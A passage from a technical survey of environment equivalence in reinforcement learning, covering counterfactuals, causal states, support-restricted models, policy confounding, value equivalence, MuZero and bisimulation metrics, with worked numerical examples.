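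Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) therefore calculate a range of answers in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*. They list every deterministic rule for one step, treat the probabilities of the rules as unknown, and find the lowest and highest answers that fit the transition probabilities. In Armstrong's first environment, let p be the probability that a would lead to x₁ and b would lead to y₁. The transition probabilities allow p to be anything from 0 to 1/2. If a led to x₁, the probability that b would have led to y₁ is 2p, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Lally and colleagues usually narrow such ranges with two further assumptions, but these don't constrain actions with no possible outcome in common, such as a and b.

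Armstrong gets a definite answer of 1/2 only because his scripts make the tosses for different actions independent. An earlier technical note, *Counterfactuals on POMDP*, uses another convention, in which a single agent asks what other actions would have led to. The agent keeps what its history reveals about the hidden state at the moment of choice, and the environment tosses all later coins again. If a led to x₁, this gives "b leads to y₂" a probability of 1/2 in the first environment and 0 in the third, as the scripts do. But under this convention there is no difference between the machine with u and v and the merged one, since the coin is tossed again in both. The convention also implies that repeating a in the first environment might have led to x₂.

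Copies of an agent have an advantage, because someone can compare their results. Suppose two copies share one of Armstrong's environments and succeed if at least one of them reaches x₂ or y₂. If both take the same action, they share the toss and succeed with probability 1/2 in all three environments. If they take different actions, they succeed with probability 3/4 in the first two and 1/2 in the third. So taking different actions helps in the first two environments but makes no difference in the third. Over many runs, someone could also use their pooled records to tell whether they are in one of the first two environments or in the third. If we treat the pair as one agent that takes two actions and receives two observations, the third environment is no longer equal to the others under every policy.

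## A controller that leaves some actions untried

Pooling the records of several copies doesn't help with actions that no copy took. Equality under every policy covers those actions too, which may be more than an agent needs if it has settled on one policy. If predictions only have to hold under that policy, a finite model may be enough for an environment that would otherwise need an infinite one. But the smaller model is of no use to an agent that is considering a different policy.

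### Three things to predict

Baltieri and colleagues study a fixed agent in a fixed environment and distinguish three things an observer might want to predict. The *environment's response* is what the agent would observe after any sequence of actions. The *agent's response* is what the agent would do after any sequence of observations. The *joint process* is the sequence of actions and observations that the two produce together, so it has no inputs.

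Each has its own causal states, because two histories share a causal state when they give the same predictions, and the predictions differ in the three cases. Suppose an environment tosses a fair coin at every step whatever the agent does, and the agent calls the last face it saw with probability 0.9. The environment's response has one causal state because no history changes the odds of the next toss, but the joint process has two because the odds of the next call depend on the last face.

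Describing the agent's responses can also require states that describing the joint process doesn't. For example, an agent's reaction to a red light may depend on what it saw earlier. If its environment never shows a red light, those different reactions never appear in the joint process.

### The hidden coin and a controller that resets it

Baltieri and colleagues' main example is the boxed coin from the first section. The agent can reset or hold the coin, and the sensor is wrong one time in five. Each reading of heads multiplies the odds that the coin shows heads by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each reading of tails divides them by 4. The belief therefore depends only on how many more heads than tails the sensor has reported since the last reset, including the reading that came with the reset.

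| Surplus of heads readings | Odds of heads | Belief in heads | Chance that the next reading is heads, if the agent holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.941 | 0.765 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.985 | 0.791 |

If the belief in heads is p, the next reading under "hold" is heads with probability 0.2 + 0.6p, so different beliefs give different predictions. An agent that keeps holding can reach any surplus, positive or negative. The environment's response therefore has infinitely many causal states, one for each integer.

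Most of the differences between these beliefs hardly matter in practice. All beliefs with a surplus of three or more lie between 0.985 and 1, so the probabilities that any two of them give a future event differ by less than 0.016. A tester who tolerates small errors could merge these beliefs, but exact equality under every policy requires keeping them separate.

A simple controller, an agent with a fixed rule and a small memory, now operates the box. It resets the coin and then holds once. If that hold gives tails, the controller resets again. If it gives heads, the controller holds once more and then resets regardless of what the sensor reports. The controller has three causal states, one for each point in this routine, and the joint process has five.

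| State of the joint process | Belief in heads | Action | Chance of reading heads | Next state after heads | Next state after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: about to reset | makes no difference | reset | 0.5 | B | C |
| B: first hold, after heads | 0.8 | hold | 0.68 | D | A |
| C: first hold, after tails | 0.2 | hold | 0.32 | E | A |
| D: second hold, after heads twice | 0.941 | hold | 0.765 | A | A |
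| E: second hold, after tails then heads | 0.5 | hold | 0.5 | A | A |

State A combines histories with different environment responses. When the controller is about to reset, its belief in heads can be 0.059, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 0.985, but the reset will make the evidence for that belief irrelevant. The joint process also separates some histories with the same environment response. A belief of 0.5 can occur in either A or E, and the controller acts differently in the two.

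Under some further assumptions, which this example meets, the joint process has at most as many causal states as there are pairs of an environment state and an agent state. Baltieri and colleagues consider this bound uninformative here because the environment has infinitely many states. The bound becomes informative if we count only the pairs that occur, of which there are nine: five before a reset, two before a first hold and two before a second.

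### Restricting the environment model to supported actions

An action is *supported* after a history if the agent takes it with positive probability at that point. Baltieri and colleagues define a *support-restricted* environment model, which gives the usual observation probabilities for supported actions. For any other action, it outputs the failure symbol ⊥ and moves to a sink state, where it outputs ⊥ forever.

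For a supported action a after history h, the joint process supplies the observation probabilities:

P(o | h, a) = P(a, o | h) / P(a | h).

This is the division by the policy's action probabilities from the first section, and it also explains why the joint process determines the restricted model. Two histories in the same joint causal state have the same P(a, o | h) for every action and observation, so they support the same actions and give the same ratios. After any action and observation that can follow, they are again in the same joint state, so the same argument applies at each later step. The two histories therefore belong to the same restricted state (Theorem 16). The transition probabilities come from the same ratios (Theorem 17), and once the sink is added, the joint model determines the whole restricted model (Theorem 18). The restricted model has at most one more state than the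 joint model. For the controller and the coin, it has six states: the five in the table and the sink.

The restricted model can be derived from the joint model, but not the reverse, because the restricted model lists the possible actions without their probabilities. For the agent that usually calls the last face it saw, the restricted model has one ordinary state and the joint model has two.

Baltieri and colleagues describe restricted models as generally simpler than unrestricted ones. This is true of the hidden coin, but restriction can also add states, because a restricted model partly describes the agent. Suppose the environment tosses a fair coin at every step and the agent alternates between calling heads and calling tails. The unrestricted model has one state, while the restricted model has three: one where only "heads" is supported, one where only "tails" is supported, and the sink.

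The support also includes every action with positive probability, however small. If the controller took the wrong action by mistake one time in a thousand, every sequence of holds would have positive probability. The restricted model would then have to give the same predictions as the unrestricted one, which would require infinitely many states, even though the controller's behaviour would barely change.

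### What untried actions would do

Suppose a second box works like the first but pays a prize on the third hold in a row. The controller never holds more than twice, so the two boxes produce the same joint process and, by Theorem 18, the same restricted model. No amount of data from this controller could show which box it has. The controller's present policy has the same expected value with either box for any goal that depends only on the history. But the best policy may differ, because holding three times in a row wins the prize from only one of them.

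If two environments agree under the policy in use, that is therefore enough to evaluate the policy, but not to choose a better one. AIXI has the same limitation, since its value estimates are guaranteed to converge only for the policy it follows.

The failure symbol at least marks the questions that can't be answered from the data. A neural network trained on the same data has no such symbol and produces a prediction for any action.

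### Policy confounding

Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, showed experimentally how an agent can learn to rely on regularities that its own policy creates, which they call *policy confounding*. In the Frozen T-Maze, one of their three small grid worlds, the agent must walk to the goal at the far end whose colour matches a green or purple signal. It always sees its location, but it sees the signal only at the start and has to remember it. The reward is +1 for reaching the right goal, −1 for reaching the wrong one, and −0.1 for each step.

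A trained agent in the maze takes one route after a green signal and another after a purple one. From the second step on, its location reveals the signal's colour, so it can forget the signal without losing reward. Suau and colleagues call a representation *Markov* if it preserves rewards and transitions for all states and actions, and they compare this condition to bisimulation. A *π-Markov* representation only has to preserve them for the states that policy π visits and the actions it takes there. In the maze, a Markov representation needs both the signal and the location, but once the agent has left the start, the location alone is π-Markov for the trained policy.

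To test what the agents had learned, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which pushed the agent from one route to the other. They trained some agents with PPO, an algorithm that learns only from data collected by the current policy. These agents at first improved both with and without ice. Once they had committed to their routes, their performance on the ice fell, because they used their location to choose a goal and went to the wrong one. An agent with a fixed policy can still fail in this way if the environment pushes it somewhere it doesn't normally go. Baltieri and colleagues exclude this possibility by keeping the environment fixed as well.

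Agents trained with DQN, which learns from a store of past experience, did well with and without ice when the store held 100,000 steps. When it held only the latest 10,000, their performance on the ice fell too, since nearly all the stored data then came from similar policies. Replacing 20% of the PPO agents' actions with random ones also prevented the decline in this maze, but it wasn't enough in a second world, where the agent has to fetch a key before opening a door.

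Suau and colleagues designed these worlds to expose the problem and make no claim about how common it is elsewhere. Their experiments test policies rather than models that predict observations, so they illustrate the distinction between the two kinds of representation but don't test Baltieri and colleagues' theorems.

### Later work on rare and untried actions

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) found that PPO can avoid the problem in the same three worlds if it learns from *advantages*. An action's advantage is its expected return minus the average return the agent expects, given what its representation retains. Suppose the representation contains only the location, and the agent takes the best action 90% of the time. Next to the door, moving right has an advantage of only 0.006 with the key, because the agent almost always has the key there, and −0.994 without it. The rare case therefore has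 a large effect on learning when it occurs.

PPO normally uses advantages, but most versions rescale them within each batch of data. When Suau rescaled them, the failure returned, and he suggests that this rescaling explains the earlier results. The remedy can only give more weight to rare cases that are in the data, so it can't help if the agent never arrives at the door without the key. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) instead proposes changing the data by running a separate exploration policy at the start of each training episode. The agent then has to learn from wherever that policy leaves it.

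Similar failures occur in models that predict the effects of actions. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained such models on recordings of experts. In one task the expert pushes a block to a target, so it moves towards the block whenever the block is far away. If the state determines the expert's action in this way, a model can fit the recordings while ignoring the action it receives as input. Nam and colleagues then tested the models on tasks such as steering around the block, where the states and actions were familiar separately but rare in combination. Models of several types did worse on these tasks. Predictors that received the true state instead of images also did worse, so errors in processing the images can't be the whole explanation.

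More varied data may help, though the measured gains are modest. *Beyond Validation Loss* (Sun, Simchowitz and Song, 2026) compares two versions of a robot policy that had similar success rates on a single attempt, though one could succeed from more starting positions if it had many attempts. Sun and colleagues used data from each version to train a network that ranks possible actions, and checked the rankings in a simulator, where guessing would get 50% of pairs right. With the more varied data, the network ranked 58.9% of pairs correctly in one task and 53.4% in another, compared with 54.7% and 52.1% with the less varied data.

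Another approach is to change the policy slowly. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example of what can go wrong otherwise. An agent treats two states as one because they have almost the same value under its current policy, which nearly always takes action 1. It is in the first state 90% of the time. Action 2 gives a reward of 2 there but −20 in the second state. An agent that has seen action 2 succeed may switch to it entirely, and its average reward will then be 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2. Merging the states did little harm while the agent rarely took action 2, but now the agent cannot avoid action 2 in the second state while taking it in the first.

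Delgrange and colleagues therefore limit how far each action's probability can move in one update. If the limit is a factor of 1.5, an action with probability 0.01 can rise to at most 0.015, and the agent can collect new data before the next update. They prove that repeated updates of this kind converge to the best possible value if there are finitely many states and actions and the agent knows exactly how each action compares with the current policy. The proof also requires a starting policy that gives every action positive probability in every state, because an action that starts at zero stays at zero, however good it is.

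## Models that need only predict values

A support-restricted model makes no predictions about actions that the agent never takes. A model can also ignore differences between outcomes that have the same value to the agent. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) proposes a standard of this kind, *value equivalence*, for agents that learn a model of their environment and plan with it. Because a model of limited capacity can't get everything right, it only has to give the same results as the environment in value calculations for a chosen set of policies and functions.

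### The Bellman operator

Grimm and colleagues work with MDPs in which the agent sees the state and chooses its action from the current state alone. A model gives the expected reward r(s, a) for each state and action, and the probability p(s′ | s, a) of each next state. Let v be any function that assigns a number to each state, for example a guess at the future reward from there. The *Bellman operator* of a policy π turns v into a new function:

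T_π v(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · [r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)].

The Bellman operator for a policy π maps a value function v to a new one, which gives each state the expected reward for one step plus the discounted value, under v, of the next state. Applying the operator repeatedly, starting from any v, converges to v_π, the true value of the policy from each state.

Two models with the same states and actions are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if T_π v is the same in both models for every policy π and every function v in those sets. Adding a policy or a function can only remove models from the class equivalent to the true model. If the sets contain all policies and all functions, only the true model is left, because setting v to 0 everywhere determines the expected rewards, and setting v to 1 at one state and 0 elsewhere then determines the probability of moving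 to that state.

Much smaller sets of policies and functions are enough to identify the transition probabilities. If two models have the same expected rewards and agree on some functions, they also agree on every weighted sum of those functions, so one policy for each action ("always a", "always b") and one function for each state are sufficient. Grimm and colleagues state the result about weighted sums without requiring equal rewards, but without that requirement an error in the reward could cancel an error in the transition probabilities for a function v but not for 2v.

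### How fast the acceptable class shrinks

Suppose that the rewards are known and only the transition probabilities are in question. For m independent policies and k linearly independent functions, Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of acceptable models has dimension at most

|S| · (|S||A| − mk),

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The dimension counts the probabilities that can still vary freely. With three states and two actions there are six pairs of state and action, each with three probabilities that add up to 1, so an unrestricted model has 12 free numbers. The table uses the policies "always a" and "always b", and assumes that every true transition probability is positive.

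| Functions, as values at the three states | Bound | Actual dimension |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 12 | 6 |
| (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | 6 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The bound for one function rules nothing out, but the function (1, 0, 0) fixes the probability of moving to the first state from every pair, leaving only the split between the other two states undetermined. The bound is too high because its proof doesn't use the requirement that probabilities add up to 1. It is exact if one of the functions is constant, since a constant function gives no information about where the agent goes.

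The policies must also be independent in every state. The paper's definition requires this only in some state, so the bound can fail. If two policies both choose action a in the second and third states, no set of functions can determine what action b does there, and four numbers remain free even though the bound is 0.

### Names of states and averages of rewards

The strictest version of value equivalence can distinguish bisimilar states, because its functions can assign them different values. In the four-state machine of the second section, every step gives a reward of 1, and s leads to t or t′ with probability 1/2 each. Suppose that in a model of this machine, s always leads to t′. All the states in both machines are bisimilar, and every policy has the same value in both. But if the function v is 1 at t and 0 elsewhere, the reward for one step from s plus the discounted expected value of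 v at the next state is 1 + γ/2 in the original and 1 in the model.

Yet the same strict version compares only expected rewards, so it treats a state that always gives a reward of 1 as the same as one that gives 0 or 2 with equal probability. Bisimulation distinguishes these states, and an agent that sees its rewards could soon do so too.

Choosing the functions differently removes the dependence on names. Grimm and colleagues consider an agent that can represent only functions constant within each of several groups of states. For this agent, two models are interchangeable if they have the same expected rewards and the same probabilities of moving between groups.

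### A worse predictor that plans better

A three-state example from the same paper shows what a planner can gain. Entering s₁ gives a reward of 1, and s₂ and s₃ always lead back to s₁, so the agent does best by staying in s₁ as often as possible. The learner can only represent models that give s₁ and s₃ equal probability after each action in s₁.

| Next state from s₁ | Environment | Most likely model | Value-based model |
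|---|---|---|---|
| s₁, s₂, s₃ after action a | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |
| s₁, s₂, s₃ after action b | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |

Standard training picks the model that makes the observed transitions most likely. A planner using this model chooses b, because 0.4 is more than 0.3. The value-based model matches the environment as closely as it can on the single function (1, 0, 0). Its detailed predictions for a are badly wrong, since it never predicts s₂ and often predicts s₃, which never occurs. But it predicts that staying in s₁ is more likely under a than under b, so the planner correctly chooses a and earns about 0.71 per step in the long run instead of 0.625.

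Grimm and colleagues tested this advantage in 2020 on three small tasks: catching a falling ball (250 states), crossing four rooms (68 states) and balancing a pole on a cart. They collected data with random actions, trained models of both kinds at various capacities, planned with each model, and measured how well the resulting policy performed in the real task. In the first two tasks, they limited capacity by forcing every transition through a small number of intermediate categories. The value-based models generally led to better policies, especially when capacity was low. For the ball and the rooms, some of the functions used in training were true value functions of random policies, which a learner wouldn't normally have. The method also worked with functions drawn from those the agent could represent.

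### Correct values for whole policies

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) avoids the awkward choice of functions by comparing k applications of the Bellman operator instead of one. As k grows, the starting function matters less, and in the limit only the policy's value remains. A model is *proper value equivalent* for a set of policies if each policy has the same value in the model as in the environment, from every state.

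Many different models can predict the correct values for every policy. Suppose a machine with one action alternates between two states, with a reward of 1 for leaving s₁ and 0 for leaving s₂. With γ = 1/2, the states have values 4/3 and 2/3. A model in which each state leads back to itself, with a reward of 2/3 per step in s₁ and 1/3 in s₂, gives the same values. Grimm and colleagues call such a pair a ring and a false ring. An agent that sees its rewards can tell the two apart after one step, so they fail the test of equality under every policy.

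The false model of the ring gives the correct values at only one discount rate. At γ = 0.9, the true values of the ring's states are 5.26 and 4.74, but the model predicts 6.67 and 3.33.

In a proper value equivalent model, features that don't affect the reward, such as the background of an image, can also behave in any way. Grimm and colleagues' proof uses models in which the background jumps to one fixed picture and stays there.

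Such a model is still good enough for planning. Let π̃ be a best policy in the model and π* a best policy in the environment. In the model, the value of π̃ is at least that of π*. Both policies have the same values in the environment as in the model, so π̃ is also optimal in the environment. The values only have to match for deterministic policies, because some deterministic policy is always optimal in an MDP.

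The class of models that give the correct value for every deterministic, memoryless policy can be larger than the class that do so for every policy. Suppose the agent can collect a reward of 1, which ends the game, or wait. Waiting takes one step in the environment and two in the model, which passes through an extra state. A deterministic policy that looks only at the current state either collects at once or never, so it is worth 1 or 0 in both. With γ = 1/2, a policy that tosses a fair coin at each chance to collect is worth 2/3 in the environment and 4/7 in the model. A policy that uses memory to wait exactly once and then collect is worth 1/2 in the environment and 1/4 in the model. Collecting at once is still the optimal policy in both.

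Leaving out even one deterministic policy removes the guarantee. If that policy is the only optimal one, the model may undervalue it, causing a planner that relies on the model to choose another.

### MuZero and the policy it follows

DeepMind's MuZero algorithm learned to play Go, chess and Atari games at a very high level by planning with a learned model. It turns the current observation into an internal state, then computes later internal states from the actions the agent took. From each internal state it predicts the next reward, the future value and the agent's choice of action. Training compares these predictions with the rewards received and with the results of a search through possible action sequences. The internal states don't have to contain enough information to redraw the screen.

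Grimm and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of MuZero's training objective, that the square of the model's error about the value of the current policy is at most a constant times the average training error. Reducing the training error therefore lowers an upper limit on the value error. They assume that the value estimates are not much worse in some states than on average. In a random environment, the limit can't reach zero because the training error includes the unpredictable part of the rewards.

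The guarantee covers only the policy that produced the data, and matching the value of one policy constrains the model very little. Suppose an agent in a single state can take action a, which gives a reward of 2, or action b, which gives 0. If it chooses by tossing a fair coin, it receives an average reward of 1 per step. A model with the two rewards swapped gives this policy the correct value, but a planner that uses the model will always choose b and receive no reward. By contrast, the first section showed that the full distribution over histories under the same coin-tossing policy determines the whole environment. MuZero would not make this particular mistake, because its training objective also requires it to predict the reward after each action taken, which constrains the model more than the bound alone suggests.

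Grimm and colleagues tried to widen the guarantee by storing the agent's earlier policies and training the model to predict their values as well. They compared this version with their own implementation of MuZero on 57 Atari games, using 500 million frames per game and three runs of each. The new version's average score was higher in 32 games, lower in 21 and the same in four. A statistical test on the scores gave p = 0.044, which is modest evidence of an improvement.

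A smaller experiment with 104 states in four rooms supports the theory more directly. Grimm and colleagues trained 120 models for each of several values of k. When k was larger, the trained models differed more from one another, and more of them led to good plans. One model allowed diagonal moves that are impossible in the environment, but its errors cancelled out in the values. When the researchers limited the models' capacity, training on only deterministic policies led to better plans than training on all kinds of policies.

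These 2021 experiments left open how well approximate models perform when the set of policies is incomplete. Such models can perform badly, as in the *Deep SPI* example in the previous section, where an agent merged two states of nearly equal value and then lost reward by changing its policy.

### From one utility to all of them

Value equivalence applies functions to states. If we apply the functions to complete histories instead, the names of hidden states no longer matter, and value equivalence becomes equality under every policy.

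Suppose the interaction lasts a fixed number of steps, and let a utility U assign a bounded number to each complete history. As the first section noted, if environments μ and ν are equal under every policy, each policy has the same expected utility in both. For the converse, assume that every policy has the same expected utility in both environments for every bounded U. For any history g, let U be 1 for g and 0 for every other history. The expected utility is then the probability of g, so P(g | π, μ) = P(g | π, ν) for every g and π, and the environments are equal under every policy. If the interaction never ends, the same proof works with a utility that is 1 for histories that begin with g and 0 for all others.

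Matching expected values for a single utility function is generally not enough to show that two environments are the same. Suppose the child who can ask one parent about its career might also hear "pilot", a career with utility 5.5, halfway between 1 for a doctor and 10 for a banker. In one environment, both parents always answer "pilot". In the other, the parent whom the child asks answers "banker" or "doctor" with probability 1/2 each. Every policy has an expected utility of 5.5 in both environments, but the child can tell them apart from a single answer. A child that wanted a guaranteed utility of at least 5 would prefer the first environment.

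If there were only two possible answers, the original utility would have been enough. Asking the mother would then be worth 1 + 9p, where p is the probability that she says "banker", so p can be calculated from the value of asking her. The same holds for the father. How much a goal leaves undetermined therefore depends on the environment as well as the goal. This proof doesn't cover utilities over hidden states, which a later section discusses.

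### Grouping experience by goal

Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, start from a goal instead of a model. They define a goal as a preference ordering over probability distributions of sequences of observations and actions. All distributions that the agent likes equally well form one *telic state*. Two policies are equivalent for a goal if they lead to distributions in the same telic state.

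In one example, an agent pulls one of two levers and wants a certain expected number of wins. If the left lever wins with probability 0.8 and the right with probability 0.2, an agent that pulls each lever half the time expects five wins in ten pulls. Any other way of winning half the time on average belongs to the same telic state, even if the levers pulled and the order of the wins are quite different.

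Amir and colleagues keep the environment fixed, but the definition extends naturally to comparing environments. We can call two environments the same for a goal if every policy leads to the same telic state in both. Environments that are equal under every policy produce identical distributions, so they are the same for any such goal, including goals that no expected utility can represent, such as keeping the variance of one's winnings low. The two environments with the pilot count as the same for a child that cares only about expected salary.

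A telic state describes what the agent wants, which isn't always what it needs to remember. Suppose the agent doesn't know which of two levers is better. If only wins count, a win on the left and a win on the right are equally good experiences, but they are evidence for pulling different levers next, so causal states would separate them. Amir and colleagues accept that grouping past experience into telic states loses information and may lead to worse decisions than Bayesian updating. They propose this grouping as an account of how animals form concepts, and illustrate it by fitting goals to the choices of rats that had learned to find sugar water by following odours.

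### Recovering a model from competence

One can assume an agent's goal and infer the environment from its behaviour, instead of inferring the goal. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives conditions under which this recovers all the transition probabilities. The agent must see the state, accept many different goals, and succeed at them nearly as often as possible. The theorem is about what an observer can work out from the agent's policy, so it doesn't imply that the agent stores the probabilities anywhere.

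The method offers the agent a bet. Suppose an action leads from one state to another with an unknown probability p, and the agent can return to the first state and try again. The agent can succeed in two ways. It can take action a first and then make the transition at most k times in n attempts, or take action b first and then make it more than k times. Its first action shows which result it treats as more likely.

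With n = 10 and p = 0.3, the chance of at most two transitions is 0.38 and the chance of at most three is 0.65. A perfect agent therefore starts with b when k = 2 and with a when k = 3, and the observer estimates p as 3/10. For a perfect agent this estimate is always within 1/n of the truth, because the median number of successes lies within one of np. The estimate is less precise for an imperfect agent. If the agent only has to reach 60% of the best possible success rate, it may choose either action at k = 2, since the chance of at most two transitions (0.38) is about 62% of the chance of more than two (0.62).

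The goals in this argument are almost questions about probabilities, so it isn't surprising that a competent agent's behaviour reveals those probabilities. Because most agents are better at some tasks than at others, *World Models in Pieces* (2026) considers one transition at a time. For each transition, it looks for goals whose best possible success rate depends on that transition's probability and on no other. An agent that is reliable on those goals can reveal that probability, even if it fails at other goals. The analysis uses low failure rates on short goals, whereas the earlier theorem used very long goals to make up for a high failure rate.

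*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) examines how much an observer can learn about an environment from the policy of an agent with a single goal. The policy is deterministic, depends only on the current state, and is optimal for some non-constant reward on states. If the observer initially considers all transition probabilities equally plausible, the policy provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions.

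There are mⁿ such policies, and by symmetry each is optimal in an equal share of all environments, because exchanging the effects of two actions in a state turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is best. Ties have probability zero. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ, which amounts to n log₂ m bits of information. No policy of this kind could provide more, because there are only mⁿ of them.

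With three states and two actions, the agent's choices give an observer three bits about an environment with 12 free numbers. Grimm and colleagues' three-state example is one of the rare exceptions, because the choice of action doesn't matter in s₂ or s₃. An observer who knew this in advance would learn only one bit, from the agent's choice in s₁, which is that a is more likely than b to keep the agent there. That bit is enough to act optimally, which is why a model that describes a so strangely could still produce the right plan.

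Harwood and colleagues have not yet extended the result to policies that are random, use memory or are suboptimal, or to agents that can't see the state. When the state is hidden, the link between utilities and distributions limits what an agent's competence could reveal. In the guessing game, for example, an observer could watch an agent succeed at every goal that depends only on the history and still not learn when the coin falls.

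## Learned representations: bisimulation against self-prediction

MuZero's internal states can take any form, as long as the rewards, values and choices of action predicted from them are correct. Other methods constrain the internal states themselves, and two of these constraints derive from bisimulation. The first requires the distance between two internal states to match how far the situations they represent are from being bisimilar. The second, called *self-prediction*, requires the next internal state to be predictable from the current one.

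Both kinds of method train an *encoder*, a neural network φ that turns an image x into a short list of numbers φ(x), the encoding, from which the agent chooses its actions. Suppose a robot learns to walk in front of a screen showing a film, and two images show the robot in the same pose but different frames of the film. The two images lead to different later images, so if images count as output, they are neither bisimilar nor equal under every policy. The methods in this section can give them the same encoding because only the reward counts as output.

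### A distance between states

Exact bisimulation is brittle, because a difference of one millionth in a reward separates two states as completely as a difference of a million. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004) replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a distance, the *bisimulation metric*:

d(x, y) = maxₐ [ |R(x, a) − R(y, a)| + γ · W(P(· | x, a), P(· | y, a)) ].

Here R is the expected reward, P is the distribution of the next state and γ is the discount. W is the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Since d appears on both sides, one starts with d = 0 everywhere and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the values converge. The distance between two states is 0 exactly when they are bisimilar, under a definition of bisimulation that compares only expected rewards.

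In the nine-state machine of the second section, the starting states s and s′ produce the same reward sequences with the same probabilities, but chance decides the outcome one step earlier from s. Let γ = 1/2. States u₁ and u₂ give rewards of 1 and 2 per step forever, so d(u₁, u₂) = 1 + ½ · d(u₁, u₂), and therefore d(u₁, u₂) = 2. State t₁ always leads to u₁, while t′ leads with equal probability to a copy of u₁ or a copy of u₂. Half the probability has to move a distance of 2, so d(t₁, t′) = ½ × ½ × 2 = ½, and d(t₂, t′) is the same. State s leads to t₁ or t₂ and s′ leads to t′, so d(s, s′) = ½ × ½ = ¼.

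Both start states have a value of 1.25. The bisimulation metric is an upper bound on the difference between the optimal values of two states, and here the bound is ¼ although the difference is 0.

### Deep bisimulation for control

A robot's actions are usually continuous, which makes the maximum over actions impractical to compute. The maximum also puts two states far apart if any action separates them, even a bad one. Castro (2020) therefore averaged the rewards and transitions over the actions of the current policy, which gives the *on-policy* bisimulation metric.

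Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, turned this metric into a training objective. Their method, deep bisimulation for control (DBC), draws pairs of past experiences and adjusts the encoder to reduce

( ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖₁ − |r_x − r_y| − γ · W₂(P̂(· | φ(x), a_x), P̂(· | φ(y), a_y)) )².

The first term is the distance between the two encodings, and the other two together form the target. P̂ is a second network that predicts the next encoding as a bell curve, and W₂ is a version of the Wasserstein distance with a simple formula for bell curves. If γ is 0.9, the rewards differ by 1, and the predicted next encodings are 2 apart, then the target is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. Each update treats the target as fixed, so the encoder changes only through the first term.

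Zhang and colleagues describe bisimilar states as those with the same reward sequences under every action sequence. They present the condition on rewards and next groups as a more compact version of this definition, but the distance of ¼ between s and s′ shows that the two differ. The loss Zhang and colleagues use follows the second definition.

DBC was tested on simulated robots from the DeepMind Control suite with plain backgrounds, moving circles and natural videos. SLAC, which learns to reconstruct the images, generally did best on plain backgrounds, while DBC did substantially better than the others with videos. On a simulated highway with 20 other vehicles, DBC drove 179 metres on average. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm with no separate objective for its encoder, drove 123 metres, and the self-predictive method DeepMDP drove 107. However, DeepMDP's crashes were milder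 than DBC's, and each method had only three training runs.

### Distances that fail in practice

The on-policy metric can merge states that have different optimal actions. Suppose action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives 0 in one state, the rewards are swapped in another, and both actions lead to the same next state from either one. A policy that chooses each action with probability ½ has an expected immediate reward of ½ in both states, so the distance between them is 0.

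The DBC loss compares the rewards the agent actually received. In this example they differ half the time, so the average target is ½, which keeps the two states apart. But two images of the same state with different film frames also get an average target of ½, although their true distance is 0. A later method, RAP, corrects for this by estimating the variance of each reward and subtracting it from the squared difference. Here the average squared difference is ½ and each variance is ¼, so the corrected value is ½ − ¼ − ¼ = 0.

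The film can still affect the on-policy distance when the averages are exact. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* that such distractions never affect the original metric, but that the on-policy version is only guaranteed to be unaffected if the policy ignores them too. An optimal policy can depend on them. Suppose γ is 1/2, one action gives a reward of 1 now, and another gives a reward of 2 on the next step. Both have a discounted return of 1, so an optimal policy may take the first when the film shows a dog and the second when it shows a cat. The rewards then differ by 1 now and by 2 on the next step, so the on-policy distance between the two images is 1 + ½ × 2 = 2, though the robot is in the same pose in both.

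*Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) describes a more serious problem when rewards are rare. If the agent has received only zeros, every on-policy distance is 0 and the encoder can map all images to a single point. For deterministic environments, the paper proves that the average distance between two visited states is the average difference in their rewards divided by 1 − γ. If 1% of the visited states give a reward of 1 and the rest give 0, two random visits differ in reward about 2% of the time. With γ = 0.99, the average distance is about 2, although distances can be as large as 100. An agent whose encoder has collapsed may never find the rewards that would separate its encodings again.

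Encodings can also grow without limit. If the predictor places next encodings further apart than the real ones, the target distances rise, the encoder spreads out to match them, and the predictor may then spread out further. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prevented this by capping the length of every encoding. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no true distance exceeds 100, so the cap is 50. To counter collapse, they added a reward for surprising transitions and trained the encoder so that the action taken between two consecutive states can be predicted from their encodings.

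On a pole-balancing task that gave reward only within 1% of the usual range of angles, DBC struggled even without distractions, while SAC succeeded. When the researchers added random numbers to the observations, SAC failed too, but DBC with the cap and the extra reward for surprises still solved the task. On a second task, in which a car must climb out of a valley, the extra reward did not help DBC without the cap.

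### MICo and its kernel reading

Castro, Kastner and colleagues proposed a distance in 2021 that is easier to estimate, called MICo. It replaces the cheapest way of matching next states with independent draws:

u(x, y) = |r(x) − r(y)| + γ · E[u(x′, y′)],

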